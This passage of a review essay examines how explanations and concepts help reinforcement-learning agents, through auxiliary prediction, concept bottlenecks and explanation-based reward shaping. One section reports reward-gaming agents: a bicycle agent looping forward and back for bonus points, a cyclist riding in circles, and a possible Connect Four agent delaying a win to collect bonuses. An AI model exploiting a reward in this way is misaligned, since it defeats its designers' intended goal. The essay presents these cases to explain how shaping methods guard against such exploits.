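Every task in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments depends on which object is unique in one of a few features, and the explanations name exactly those features. They answer the criticism that their experiments are narrow by noting that the tasks cover relations, confounded features and experimentation in two kinds of environment, but evidence from a different family of tasks is more useful here.

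Predicting explanations is one of many auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning. Besides tasks based on the screen and the reward, Jaderberg and colleagues proposed extra policies that learn to activate particular units in the agent's network. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists later variants, including predicting whether an episode is about to end and predicting random features of the agent's observations. Predicting random features can improve the agent's representation even when the main task has no influence on it. This is consistent with the failure of random sentences, because a random feature of an image still depends on the image, whereas a sentence from another room contains no information about the current room.

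The closest extension of the odd-one-out work is by Nasir and colleagues, whose agent predicts a short text about its own situation. They tested it on 60 puzzles from XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of computer-generated grid worlds. The agent sees only a five-by-five patch in front of it. Nobody tells it the goal or the rules, such as which two objects combine to make a third, and it earns a single reward at the end if it succeeds. Nasir and colleagues sorted the puzzles into four difficulty levels of 15 each and ran both agents ten times on each puzzle.

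On the easy puzzles, where the goal object is already on the grid, predicting the text made no difference. On the medium ones, where the agent must first make the object, the agent that predicted text did better in all 15. On the hard ones, where the agent must also put the object next to another, it did better in 40 per cent, and neither agent could solve the other hard ones. Neither agent solved the hardest puzzles, which require lining up two objects along the way. Prediction therefore helped on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. It adds nothing when an agent can solve a puzzle from reward alone, and on the hardest puzzles better features did not help because the agents almost never reached a reward.

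Nasir and colleagues then removed parts of the text to see which mattered. On one medium puzzle, agents that predicted only the goal and subgoal did badly, with an average return of about 0.1. Agents did well when they predicted only their position and last action, or everything except the last action. On a second puzzle, both of these shorter versions did better on average than the full text. The agents therefore didn't need the line about the last action, the part that most resembles an explanation. Knowing their own position mattered more, which makes sense in a maze-like world where they see so little.

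Nasir and colleagues also found it easier to tell from the agent's internal features whether the target was in view, and these features varied in more independent directions than the reward-only agent's. But the researchers point out that this variety also rises when an agent simply learns to complete the task, so it may result from success rather than cause it.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports a similar dependence on difficulty in an experiment that used no language. An agent had to keep track of a hidden state, and an auxiliary head learned to predict that state. On simple versions of the task, the head added almost nothing because the agent already recovered the state from reward. It helped more when the task was more complex or the learning algorithm was weaker. In a harder version, the head predicted part of the next observation instead. This raised the reward only from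 0.90 to 0.93 in training conditions, but from 0.61 to 0.80 in conditions outside training, with large differences between the five runs.

### Doubts from language-model agents

Current work on auxiliary prediction often starts from a pretrained language model. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained such models both on reward and to predict the text the environment would return after each action. Adding the prediction task raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 70.0 to 77.9 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and from 60.6 to 68.6 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The gains on ALFWorld were smaller when the baseline was stronger. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 77.6 to 80.6 per cent, and from 90.8 to 91.8 per cent with a better reinforcement-learning algorithm.

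Their method builds this pattern into the loss. Instead of a fixed weight λ, they use

λ = max(0, 1 − R̄/R_max)

where R̄ is the average reward over several attempts at the same task and R_max is the highest possible reward. If the model earns a quarter of the maximum, prediction gets a weight of 0.75. Once it earns the maximum, prediction drops out. They also replaced the usual loss −log p with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word. For a word with p = 0.05, this cuts the push on that word's score from 0.95 to about 0.05, so training spends less effort on random strings such as product codes that nobody could predict.

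Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, raises serious doubt about what such gains mean. Wang trained a 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with an auxiliary loss for predicting features of the next observation, then replaced the correct targets with shuffled ones, random words or random tokens. In one set of runs, the model succeeded 68.6 per cent of the time with correct targets and 78.8 per cent on average with meaningless ones. In a second set, the figures were 57.9 and 67.9. A control with the same computation but no targets reached 48.6. Wang concludes that the extra update works as a regulariser and that the content of the predictions has no measurable effect.

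This is the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found with random sentences. The agents' starting points may explain the difference. An agent that starts with random parameters has to learn every feature it needs, and only meaningful targets can guide it. A pretrained model already has features for household objects, so it may benefit mainly from whatever keeps its training stable. Wang's targets were also observations rather than explanations, and the comparison rests on two sets of runs. Even so, when extra predictions improve a pretrained model, the gain should not be attributed to their meaning until someone has tried scrambling them. The same check would be useful for Nasir and colleagues, whose ablations remove lines of the text but never shuffle it.

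### When the extra output does harm

Training on two losses can also damage the main task. Let g be the gradient of L_task in the shared layers, which points in the direction that increases that loss fastest, and let h be the gradient of L_explanation. A small training step of size η then changes L_task by approximately

−η(|g|² + λ g·h)

When the task gradient g and the explanation gradient h point in similar directions, g·h is positive and learning to explain speeds up learning to act. A negative g·h slows that learning, and if λ g·h is below −|g|², the step makes the agent worse at its task. The formula also shows why the gain can be large when rewards are rare. While g is close to zero, the agent learns almost nothing from reward, but h still changes the features, so those changes are already in place when a reward comes.

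Harm of this sort does occur. *Wiring Matters* (2026) describes a robot policy with an extra head that predicts affordances, the actions that an object allows. In preliminary experiments, the policy stopped following instructions once the affordance loss could change the shared layers. The remedy was to block that loss from the shared layers and pass the head's output to the policy through a separate connection. This protects the main task, but it also stops the extra loss from shaping the shared layers, which is how Lampinen and colleagues expect explanations to help. In Wang's experiments with a model of 8 billion parameters, two of three runs with correct targets at full weight failed and did not recover, while runs with meaningless targets or a lower weight remained stable.

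### Who writes the sentences

In both the odd-one-out rooms and the grid worlds, a program with full access to the environment writes the explanations. This is easy and the explanations are always accurate, but few real tasks come with such a program. Lampinen and colleagues propose that people could annotate recordings of an agent's behaviour, since explaining is a natural way for people to give feedback. They also suggest that large pretrained models could describe objects, but warn that these models may not know the causal structure of a particular task. Their experiments don't show how well an agent would learn from explanations that are sometimes wrong or worded differently by different people.

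A person who already speaks the language can learn from one explanation, but these agents had to learn the words along with the task, which took many repetitions of nearly identical sentences. Having people write that many would be expensive. Lampinen and colleagues hope that agents with experience of explanations across many kinds of task could learn to use new explanations more quickly.

In some fields, no one can write the explanations. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of protein structure prediction, which neural networks do well but people understand poorly. Some such problems may have no simple explanation, and an agent that had to follow one strictly would do worse. The researchers argue that making explanations an extra output is comparatively safe here, because the policy can still use features that the explanations don't mention.

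## The case for feeding concepts into the decision

When explanations are an extra output, the policy is free to use features they omit, but people can't influence the policy by changing them. If the agent in the four-object room wrongly predicts "only square", replacing "square" with "striped" doesn't change where it walks. Researchers who build concept bottlenecks give up some of that freedom so that a person can read what a decision is based on, correct a wrong concept while the agent is running, and see the behaviour change.

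### The bottleneck step by step

Most concept-based agents follow a design for image classifiers from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020). One task in the paper was to grade the severity of arthritis from a knee X-ray. The first part of the network, g, turns the X-ray into ten numbers for concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second part, f, takes only those ten numbers and outputs a grade. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can replace the bone spur number, and f computes a new grade.

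The two parts can learn in three ways. In independent training, g learns to predict concepts from images while f learns to predict grades from the true concepts, so f never learns from g's mistakes. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included. In joint training, both learn at once from L_task + λ·L_concept, the same kind of sum that researchers use for an extra output. The only difference is that f's sole input is the concept values.

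On the X-rays, the bottleneck slightly improved performance. The joint version had a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 0.441 for an ordinary network, and the sequential version matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. On a second task, identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour, the bottleneck made the network somewhat less accurate. The joint version got 19.9 per cent of the birds wrong and the other two versions about 24 per cent, against 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network and 16.2 per cent for a network that predicted the attributes as an extra output.

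The bottleneck did help under unfamiliar conditions. For training, Koh and colleagues pasted images of each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test images, compared with 48.2 per cent for the joint bottleneck. Each attribute belongs to several species, so it had appeared against several backgrounds in training, and the background did not predict it well. The researchers caution that an arbitrary list of concepts would not necessarily help in this way.

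Correcting two concepts per X-ray lowered the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best grades once every concept was correct, but slightly worse ones without corrections, as expected, since its f had learned only from true values. One jointly trained network did worse after correction. Its λ was only 0.01, so training had done little to make its concept values match the real concepts.

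### What leaks through the concept values

A concept value is usually a number such as 0.83, not a yes or no, and it can carry information about other things. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a network to score images for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using a collection that contained neither digit. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The true answer for both concepts was always no, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time. The scores reflect how closely a digit resembles a 4 or a 5, and that resemblance helps identify the digit.

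The first network had learned its scores without any training on the odd-or-even task. Joint training makes such leakage worse, because it encourages concept values to carry any information that helps with the final task. In another experiment, the right answer depended on three independent concepts, but the bottleneck could hold only two. The jointly trained network still scored 0.999 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, while a network given the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875.

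Leakage undermines both advantages of the design. A person who reads "4: 0.83" doesn't know what information the policy is getting from that number, and overwriting it with a 1 also erases whatever else it carried. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses designs that reduce every value to a yes or no. That leaves less room for leakage, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits.

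### Correcting robots in a game of tag

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the bottleneck to teams of agents. One team defends a goal location against another, and an agent can remove an opponent by tagging it at close range. Only the defenders learn, while the attackers follow a script that sends them along the left side, along the right side, or in random directions.

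Before acting, each defender predicts five kinds of concept that an expert chose: whether an opponent is within tagging range, which strategy the attackers are following, which opponent to pursue, and the angle and distance to each opponent. One version of the policy acts on these predictions alone. Another predicts only tagging range, strategy and target, but adds a side channel of unlabelled numbers that carry other information to the policy. Training pushes the side channel to be uncorrelated with the concepts. The table shows the defenders' win rate in per cent.

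| Setting | All concepts | All concepts, every error corrected | Three concepts and a side channel | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 83 | 84 | 51 | 19 |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 74 | 80 | 55 | 16 |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 78 | 86 | 32 | 31 |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 25 | 95 | 10 | 35 |

In simulation, the policy performed much better with concepts. But the policy without them didn't receive the expert's labels in any form, so the difference in performance reflects both the bottleneck and the labels.

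The best evidence for correcting concepts comes from tests on real robots. The policies had trained only in simulation, and their predictions of angle, distance and target became far less accurate on the robots. When a program supplied the true values, the same policy won 95 per cent of its games, so the fault lay almost entirely in the concepts rather than in the decisions based on them. An ordinary policy can't be diagnosed this way. It won 35 per cent of its games by driving in circles and tagging constantly, whatever its opponents did.

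Changing a concept's value by hand also changed the agents' behavior in the way the concept's name suggests. Forcing "within range" to yes made defenders far more likely to tag, and forcing the strategy to "left" sent them left to intercept.

Correcting only some of the concepts is a more realistic use, but the results are less consistent. On the real robots, correcting range, strategy and target gave a win rate of 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent without correction. Correcting only angle and distance gave 80 per cent, but correcting range and target as well lowered it to 60. In simulation, correcting only angle and distance gave 78 per cent, against 83 without correction. That drop is small enough to be chance. Each real policy played 20 games, so the drop from 25 to 20 per cent is a single game, while the drop from 80 to 60 is four. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the larger drop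 partly to the strategy predictions, which became less accurate when the researchers corrected only range and target.

Correcting only some of an agent's predictions could plausibly do harm. Suppose a robot steers by the difference between two predicted distances and overestimates both by ten centimetres. The errors cancel out, but correcting only one makes the difference wrong by ten centimetres.

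There is firmer evidence from image classifiers. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird classifiers with side channels on 80 different lists of 50 attributes, then corrected the attributes one at a time in random orders. Even when training had made full correction beneficial on average, 91.2 per cent of the orders passed through a point where the predictions were worse than with no correction. The researchers then added a penalty to the loss:

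L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ_after − ℓ_before)

Here ℓ_before and ℓ_after are the task losses before and after one more correction, so the penalty applies only when a correction does harm. The penalty reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4 per cent and the average worst harm by 92.6 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent. These results are for single predictions. An agent's errors also affect which situations it meets next, so the penalty still needs testing on agents.

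### The cost of labels

The defenders' training required true concept values at every step, which a simulator can supply but people can't. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of labels needed in three ways. It alternates between training the concept predictor and training the policy, because a better policy reaches situations that an early one never does. It skips most of the frames the agent produces, since successive frames are nearly identical. Finally, it trains several concept predictors and requests labels for the frames on which they disagree most.

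Their agents earned nearly as much reward as an agent that receives the true concepts directly, using 300 to 500 labelled situations in three simple environments, 3,000 in the Atari video game Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. The earlier method of Zabounidis and colleagues did about as well but used between 1 and 15 million labels. The experiment therefore shows that using fewer labels didn't reduce reward, but it doesn't compare a bottleneck with an unrestricted policy. *Prism* (2026) makes that comparison for agents that play Go, and reports that adding a bottleneck didn't measurably reduce performance.

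Ye and colleagues also replaced the human labels with ones from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can read images. The agents reached 83 and 88 per cent of the maximum in two grid worlds, but less than 25 per cent in the other three environments, where the concepts included speeds and exact positions. Newer models may label these concepts better.

The researchers tested corrections by adding errors to the concept values and then correcting one concept at a time. Reward rose with the number of corrections. But they had first ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one helped on its own, so the test was unlikely to show the harm that correcting a poorly chosen subset can do.

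### Training attention towards human annotations

Another way to reduce human labelling is to train a second network to produce the labels. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for Concept-PPO in *Learning to Explain*. People marked the important regions in a collection of game screens and labelled the concept each region showed, such as "ball" or "opponent". A network learned to imitate these annotations, then supplied targets for the frames the agent encountered in training.

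The agent divides each frame into small patches, masks those that don't matter for the decision, and computes how strongly each remaining patch matches each concept. Averaging over the patches gives every concept c a weight w_c(x) for frame x. The scores for the possible actions are then

Σ_c w_c(x)·β_c

where β_c is a list of action scores that belongs to concept c and is the same for every frame. The loss penalises both poor play and attention that departs from the targets.

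Concept-PPO outscored PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in five of six Atari games, by between 18 per cent in Space Invaders and 76 per cent in Seaquest. In Pong the two scored about the same, at 20.2 and 20.6 points. The scores are averages over five test games, and in Assault the gain was smaller than the spread between test games. Concept-PPO's network also differs from PPO's, using attention in place of simple layers, so the annotations may not account for all of the gain. Running the same network without the annotations would show how much they contribute.

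In a study with 30 participants, more than 70 per cent preferred these explanations to those of three other methods. But the formula gives some reason for caution. Averaging over patches discards location, so the ball's position in Pong can affect the action only through the exact sizes of a few weights. An agent that plays Pong this well must be encoding positions in those weights, which is a form of leakage. A weight that people read as "how much the ball matters" probably also encodes where the ball is.

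### Choosing the concepts

All these designs depend on someone choosing a good list. Raman and colleagues turn their test of relevance, whether the agent would confuse situations that call for different actions, into a method for choosing one. Let Q(s, a) be the future reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The distance between two states is the largest difference that any action makes:

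D(s, s′) = max_a |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error ε of a list of concepts is the largest distance between two states that have the same concept values. In the four-object room, a list that covers colour and shape but not texture gives the same values whether the red circle or the blue square is striped. Touching the red circle earns 1 point in one case and 0 in the other, so ε is 1. Adding texture to the list reduces ε to 0.

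Their algorithm, decision-relevant selection, picks up to k concepts from a longer list so as to minimise such confusions. The guarantee is

V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)²

where V* is the reward of the best possible policy, V_c is the reward of the best policy that uses the chosen concepts, and γ is the weight on future reward. If γ is 0.99 and each step earns between 0 and 1 point, no policy can earn more than 100. The right-hand side already reaches 100 when ε is 0.005, so the guarantee is informative only for nearly perfect lists.

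The guarantee also requires correct concept predictions, because even very accurate predictors can make the two most different states look the same if their errors fall in the worst possible places. The method needs Q, which in practice comes from an already trained agent, and an error of up to δ in Q can add 4δ to ε. In the experiments, Raman and colleagues relaxed one constraint of the optimisation because it was too strict, so the guarantee doesn't fully cover their results.

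Those results are still encouraging. The researchers selected a quarter of the available concepts in five environments, including a simulation of insulin dosing. With correct concept values, their method did poorly in Pong but beat random choice and two simpler rules in the other four environments. It won by 5 per cent in Boxing and by 159 per cent in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. When concept predictions were imperfect, the method or a variant designed for such predictions was best or close to best in every environment tested.

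The comparison is between lists of concepts, so it shows how a poor list hurts performance, not whether concepts beat an unrestricted policy. On a scale from 0 to 100, two concepts limited the CartPole agent to 38, while three concepts predicted with 95 per cent accuracy let it reach 77. In a grid world, more accurate predictions made learning faster, and more concepts raised the final score.

Well-chosen concepts also made corrections more useful. After the researchers corrected a random half of the concepts, agents using the researchers' own lists earned the most reward in all four environments, though the lead ranged from 87 per cent in the grid world to 0.5 per cent in Boxing. The researchers also offer a theorem for this claim, but its two assumptions together already imply the conclusion, so the evidence has to come from the experiments.

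### When the list is incomplete

The main objection to a bottleneck is that the policy can't act on what the list omits, and in most real tasks nobody knows the full list. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed angle and distance from the defenders' concepts, for example, the win rate in the two-against-two simulation fell from 83 to 23 per cent. Even a good list may not be enough. In robot manipulation, *ConceptTree* (2026) reports that two existing bottleneck designs did poorly as tasks became more complex. A decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of simple tests, did better than a linear rule that used the same concepts.

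The usual reply is to add a side channel. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that the side channel may carry the same concept that a person is trying to correct, so the correction no longer has a clean effect. Results from the tag game support this. With a side channel in place of angle and distance, the simulated defenders won 51 per cent of their games, though results varied widely between training runs. On the real robots, correcting their three concepts lowered the win rate from 10 per cent to zero.

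*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the training is at fault and that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. On a version of the bird task with only 22 attributes, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6 per cent of the birds. A network with 500 additional unlabelled values identified 73.3 per cent, and it still improved when a person corrected its concepts. It was trained to use corrections through an extra loss that measures the error after every concept is replaced with its true value. The two networks also relied on similar concepts. For a given species, they shared an average of 4.3 of their five most important inputs, about as many as two strict bottlenecks trained from different starting points.

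This answers much of the objection for classifiers when a person corrects everything. It is less convincing for partial corrections, because Verghese and colleagues found the high rate of harmful orders in networks trained with this same loss. They also found that harm was more common when the list left out more of what mattered, which is when a side channel is most needed.

Other researchers avoid the problem by keeping concepts out of the policy's input. In *CDE* (2025), a vision-language model supplies the concepts. These may be wrong, so the agent uses them only as a noisy training signal. The policy is less exposed to bad labels, but a person can no longer steer it by correcting a concept.

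## The case for turning explanations into reward

Concepts can also affect an agent through its reward, without entering its network. In State2Explanation, by Das and colleagues, the agent earns a bonus when a separate model's explanation of its move includes a useful concept. After training, the same model generates explanations of the agent's moves for people. Das and colleagues wanted one set of explanations to help the agent learn faster and help people understand what it does.

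### Why reward is a natural place for concepts

In the board game Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. A player makes up to 21 moves, so an agent that earns points only for winning learns little about which moves helped. Anyone who adds bonuses for intermediate moves has to decide which moves to reward and by how much. State2Explanation automates the choice of moves, but setting the size of the bonus still takes trial and error unless an expert has already written a formula.

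In State2Explanation, every bonus comes with a sentence, so a designer who notices the agent playing oddly can check which sentences earned it points. If the agent instead trained on a reward function that another network had learned from examples, nobody could see why a move earned points. Being able to check this is useful whether or not agents learn as people do.

### The concepts in two games

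Das and colleagues required each concept to come from human knowledge of the game, relate to the goal and apply across many positions. They drew the Connect Four concepts from a published analysis of the game's strategy, then tried different bonuses until they found a set that worked well.

| What the move does | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Wins with four in a row | 10 |
| Blocks an opponent's win | 5 |
| Creates three in a row | 1 |
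| Gives control of the centre | 1 |
| Creates three in a row that the opponent has already blocked | 0 |
| Nothing on this list (a neutral move) | 0 |

In the second game, Lunar Lander, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to set it down on a landing pad. The list has eight concepts: moving closer to the centre, slowing down, reducing tilt, touching the ground with the left leg, touching it with the right leg, saving main-engine fuel, saving side-engine fuel, and landing without a crash. Das and colleagues took all eight from the game's existing reward function, so the explanations only put that reward into words.

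One move can involve several concepts. Connect Four has nine possible combinations and Lunar Lander has 13, and each combination has one fixed sentence. The concepts follow exact rules, so a program could label the moves without human help.

The definition leaves out moves whose benefits come later. Das and colleagues give the chess example of advancing a pawn so that the player can capture a rook two moves later. Such a move gets no concept and therefore no bonus, although delayed benefits are the hardest for an agent to learn from reward alone.

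### From a move to a bonus

A joint embedding model picks the sentences. It turns moves and sentences into short lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a move's embedding is close to that of the sentence that fits it. The embeddings have 16 numbers in Connect Four and eight in Lunar Lander.

Das and colleagues trained the Connect Four model on 327,638 moves by an expert agent, pairing each move with its correct sentence and with all eight wrong ones. The loss for each pair is

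(‖s − e‖ − y)²

where s is the embedding of the move, e is the embedding of the sentence, and ‖s − e‖ is the distance between them. The label y is 0 for a correct pair and 1 for a wrong one. At a distance of 0.3, a correct pair has a loss of 0.09 and a wrong pair 0.49. Training therefore pulls correct pairs together and pushes wrong pairs towards a distance of 1. This is a contrastive loss, meaning one that trains a model on matches and mismatches together.

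Suppose the opponent has discs at the bottom of columns 3, 4 and 5, and the agent has one at the bottom of column 2. The opponent threatens to win in column 6, so the agent plays there. The embedding model receives the boards before and after the move, plus markers for who moved and whether the game is over. It turns these into 16 numbers and measures their distance from each of the nine sentences. The distance might be 0.1 for "Play column 6 because it blocks the opponent from a win" and 0.8 for the sentence about a generic move.

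The embedding model retrieves the nearest sentence, and a look-up table converts that sentence's concept, blocking a win, into 5 points. The agent receives these points on top of the game's own reward, which is 0 because the game isn't over. Its learning algorithm, MuZero, plans ahead using a model of the game that it learns as it plays, and treats the total like any other reward. If the embedding model had wrongly retrieved the generic sentence, the agent would have earned nothing for blocking the win.

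The agent receives only the bonus, so nine numeric codes could work as well as the nine sentences for triggering it, although the codes would be useless to a person.

### What the agents gained

The Connect Four model retrieved the right sentence about 88 per cent of the time. Always choosing the neutral sentence would have been right about 49 per cent of the time, the share of neutral moves in the data. The model had the most trouble with blocked threes and with blocks, which earn the largest bonus short of a win. Although it was trained on an expert's moves, it was still right 86.1 per cent of the time when judging an agent that was learning.

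In Lunar Lander, retrieval was close to 100 per cent, but the problem was much easier. Every sentence except the one for landing mentions position, speed and tilt, and the landing sentence applied to only 809 of 323,507 moves. The other 12 sentences differ only in which legs touch the ground and which engine, if any, is firing. The model receives this information directly as input, so retrieval requires little interpretation of the situation.

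The main result for learning comes from Connect Four, where the agent with explanation-based bonuses needed about 200,000 fewer training samples than an agent without bonuses to reach a similar win rate. That figure is from the paper's text, but the graph's caption gives about 200 training steps. The caption probably omits the word "thousand", since Das and colleagues report training times for runs of about 400,000 steps, on which a difference of 200 would be invisible. Even with that correction, the two figures may not be equivalent, because the text counts samples and the caption counts steps.

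In Lunar Lander, the agent with explanation-based rewards matched one trained on the game's original reward. The design nearly guarantees this, because the two agents receive almost the same reward if the model retrieves the right sentence every time and the look-up table uses the original formulas. The result confirms that the system works as intended, but it is not evidence that explanations help.

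Das and colleagues did not train a Lunar Lander agent without the shaping reward. Doing so would be feasible, because the Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a multi-objective version of the game, returns the shaping reward separately from the points for landing or crashing.

### Whether explaining caused the gain

State2Explanation fails the three-part test set out earlier because the agent that improves never generates an explanation. It learns from rewards for good actions.

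A third agent in the Connect Four experiment received its bonuses directly from the expert's rules, with no sentence retrieval, which comes close to separating the bonuses from the explanations. Das and colleagues intended it as an upper limit, to see how much retrieval errors slow learning, and found that the errors made no significant difference. The result also shows that an agent can learn just as fast with the bonuses alone. No agent produced explanations without receiving bonuses, so the experiment can't measure any benefit of explaining.

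The gain may also be overstated, because the agent without bonuses may have been weaker than it needed to be. Das and colleagues searched for good bonus values but ran MuZero on the settings supplied with an open-source version. According to the developers' notes on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, that version's Connect Four setup was only "slightly tested".

The saving also leaves out the work of building the embedding model. Its 327,638 training moves came from an agent that could already play well, and anyone who has such an agent has less need to train another. The method would be more useful if an embedding model could learn from human commentary, or if the same model could help train many later agents. Das and colleagues suggest collecting concepts from expert commentary but did not test this.

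They accurately describe their claim as "loosely motivated" by the Protégé effect. But they later write that the system "shows promise in applying the Protégé Effect", and that developers might consider self-explaining agents as a way to speed up learning.

*Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024), a survey of how AI systems learn from one another, takes the stronger reading. It cites the experiment as evidence that "the act of giving explanations itself was helpful in aiding the teacher learning" and calls this an example of the Protégé effect. But in this experiment the embedding model gives the explanations, and its training is over before the agent's begins. The agent is the pupil, because it learns from the resulting rewards.

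### When a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

Extra reward can speed up learning but also teach an agent to do the wrong thing. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. To help it learn, a designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. If it repeats this for long enough, it earns more than it would by reaching the goal.

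Klassen recounts a similar case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The remedy is to take back the bonus when the agent undoes its progress. The lecture slides present the work of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, who proved that a bonus of the following form never changes which policies are best:

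F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before action a, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the weight on future reward. The potential, Φ, gives each state a score, which can be any function of the state. The guarantee works because the bonuses cancel out over an episode. Adding them up with their weights from the first state s₀ to the last state s_T gives

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is 0 at the end, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In the bicycle example, the agent now loses an extra 3 points for stepping back, and going forward and back again loses 2 points in total, as it did without the bonus.

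The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping won't change the final policy, but shaping can either shorten or lengthen training, according to a University of Queensland textbook. The ideal potential for each state is the future reward that the best policy would earn from there. With that potential, the best action always has an expected value of 0 and any worse action has a negative one, so the agent can choose well without looking ahead. Nobody knows these future rewards in advance, but designers can estimate them.

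In a grid where each move succeeds about 80 per cent of the time and loses the agent 1 point, one estimate of a square's value is minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8. With this estimate as the potential, a square ten steps away has a potential of −12.5. For a task that requires collecting flags in order, Ng, Harada and Russell used a potential that rises with each flag. This resembles rewarding an agent for achieving concepts, but the rewards still follow the formula. They found that such potentials could greatly reduce learning time.

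### Whether these bonuses qualify

The bonuses in Connect Four do not have the required form, because two games can reach the same board with different bonus totals. In one game, the opponent lines up three discs and the agent then blocks them, earning 5 points. In the other, the agent fills that square first, so the opponent's third disc creates no threat and the agent earns no bonus for a block. If all the other moves are neutral, the bonuses total 5 points in the first game and 0 in the second, before discounting. A potential depends only on the board, so it would give the same total in both games.

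These bonuses could also reward bad decisions. Suppose an agent can win immediately for 10 points. If it instead blocks two threats for 5 points each and then has an 80% chance of winning, it averages 18 points before discounting, or 16 if a loss costs 10 points. An agent trained on this reward might put off a certain win to collect bonuses.

The 1999 theorem does not prove that this happens, only that any other kind of bonus may produce a worse policy in some task, unless one knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the reward changes that leave the best policies unchanged in a given task, and these can include more than potentials. A game of Connect Four has to end, so an agent can't collect bonuses forever as the bicycle agent could. Das and colleagues also measured win rates, not just total reward,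 and the agents with and without bonuses won at similar rates. The bonuses therefore did no obvious harm, although the method does not rule harm out.

A safer version would be easy to write. The potential could fall by 5 whenever the opponent has an open threat and recover when the agent blocks it. The agent would still get 5 points for blocking, but it would already have lost 5 when the threat arose, so it could no longer gain points by inviting threats. The explanations for people could stay the same.

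Lunar Lander comes much closer to meeting the condition. After each step, the game's source code, *lunar_lander.py*, computes a score:

Φ = −100·distance − 100·speed − 100·|tilt| + 10 for each leg on the ground

It rewards the agent with the change in this score, minus a small penalty for fuel. An agent that drifts away from the pad and back therefore gains nothing. The appendix to State2Explanation lists the parts of the score without subtracting the previous score, but the match with the original reward suggests that the agents were rewarded for the change.

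The game still departs from the theorem in two ways. It leaves out γ, so the bonuses cancel exactly only when future reward counts as much as immediate reward. It also replaces the reward on the last step with 100 points for landing or −100 for crashing, so the agent keeps the bonuses it has built up. A spacecraft that comes to rest at the height of the pad, halfway between the pad and the edge of the screen, scores about 50 points less than one that rests at the centre. Landing earns the same points in both places, so only the bonuses make the agent aim for the pad, and they are therefore part of the task's definition as well as a learning aid.

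### What people gained

The case for State2Explanation rests on human learning as well as the agent's. Das and colleagues tested whether the same explanations could improve people's play, with 75 beginners in Connect Four and 105 in Lunar Lander, 15 in each condition. Participants played three scored games, watched a trained agent play with one type of explanation or none, then played three more scored games. The table gives the average change in score per action.

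| What participants saw | Connect Four | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.039 | −0.051 |
| The chosen action | −0.041 | −0.049 |
| The action and the estimated values of all actions | −0.104 | −0.067 |
| Concept explanations from the expert's rules | 0.256 | Not tested |
| Concept explanations from the embedding model | 0.215 | −0.043 |
| The model's explanations, grouped over time | Not tested | 0.100 |
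| The model's explanations, filtered | Not tested | 0.034 |
| The model's explanations, filtered and grouped | Not tested | 0.156 |

In Connect Four, people who saw the model's explanations improved significantly more than those who saw the estimated values, only the action, or no explanation. They did about as well as people who saw the error-free explanations. This supports the idea that one model can serve both the agent and its users.

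In Lunar Lander, the model's explanations did not help people until Das and colleagues simplified them. Almost every sentence mentioned position, speed and tilt, so people could not tell which mattered at a given moment. Das and colleagues filtered out position and tilt when they were not urgent, using thresholds that an expert set by studying the agent's flights. They also grouped repeated patterns into advice such as "For the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt". Only explanations that were both filtered and grouped did significantly better than the unprocessed ones. An explanation that can trigger the right reward is therefore not always useful to a person, and making these useful took further expert work.

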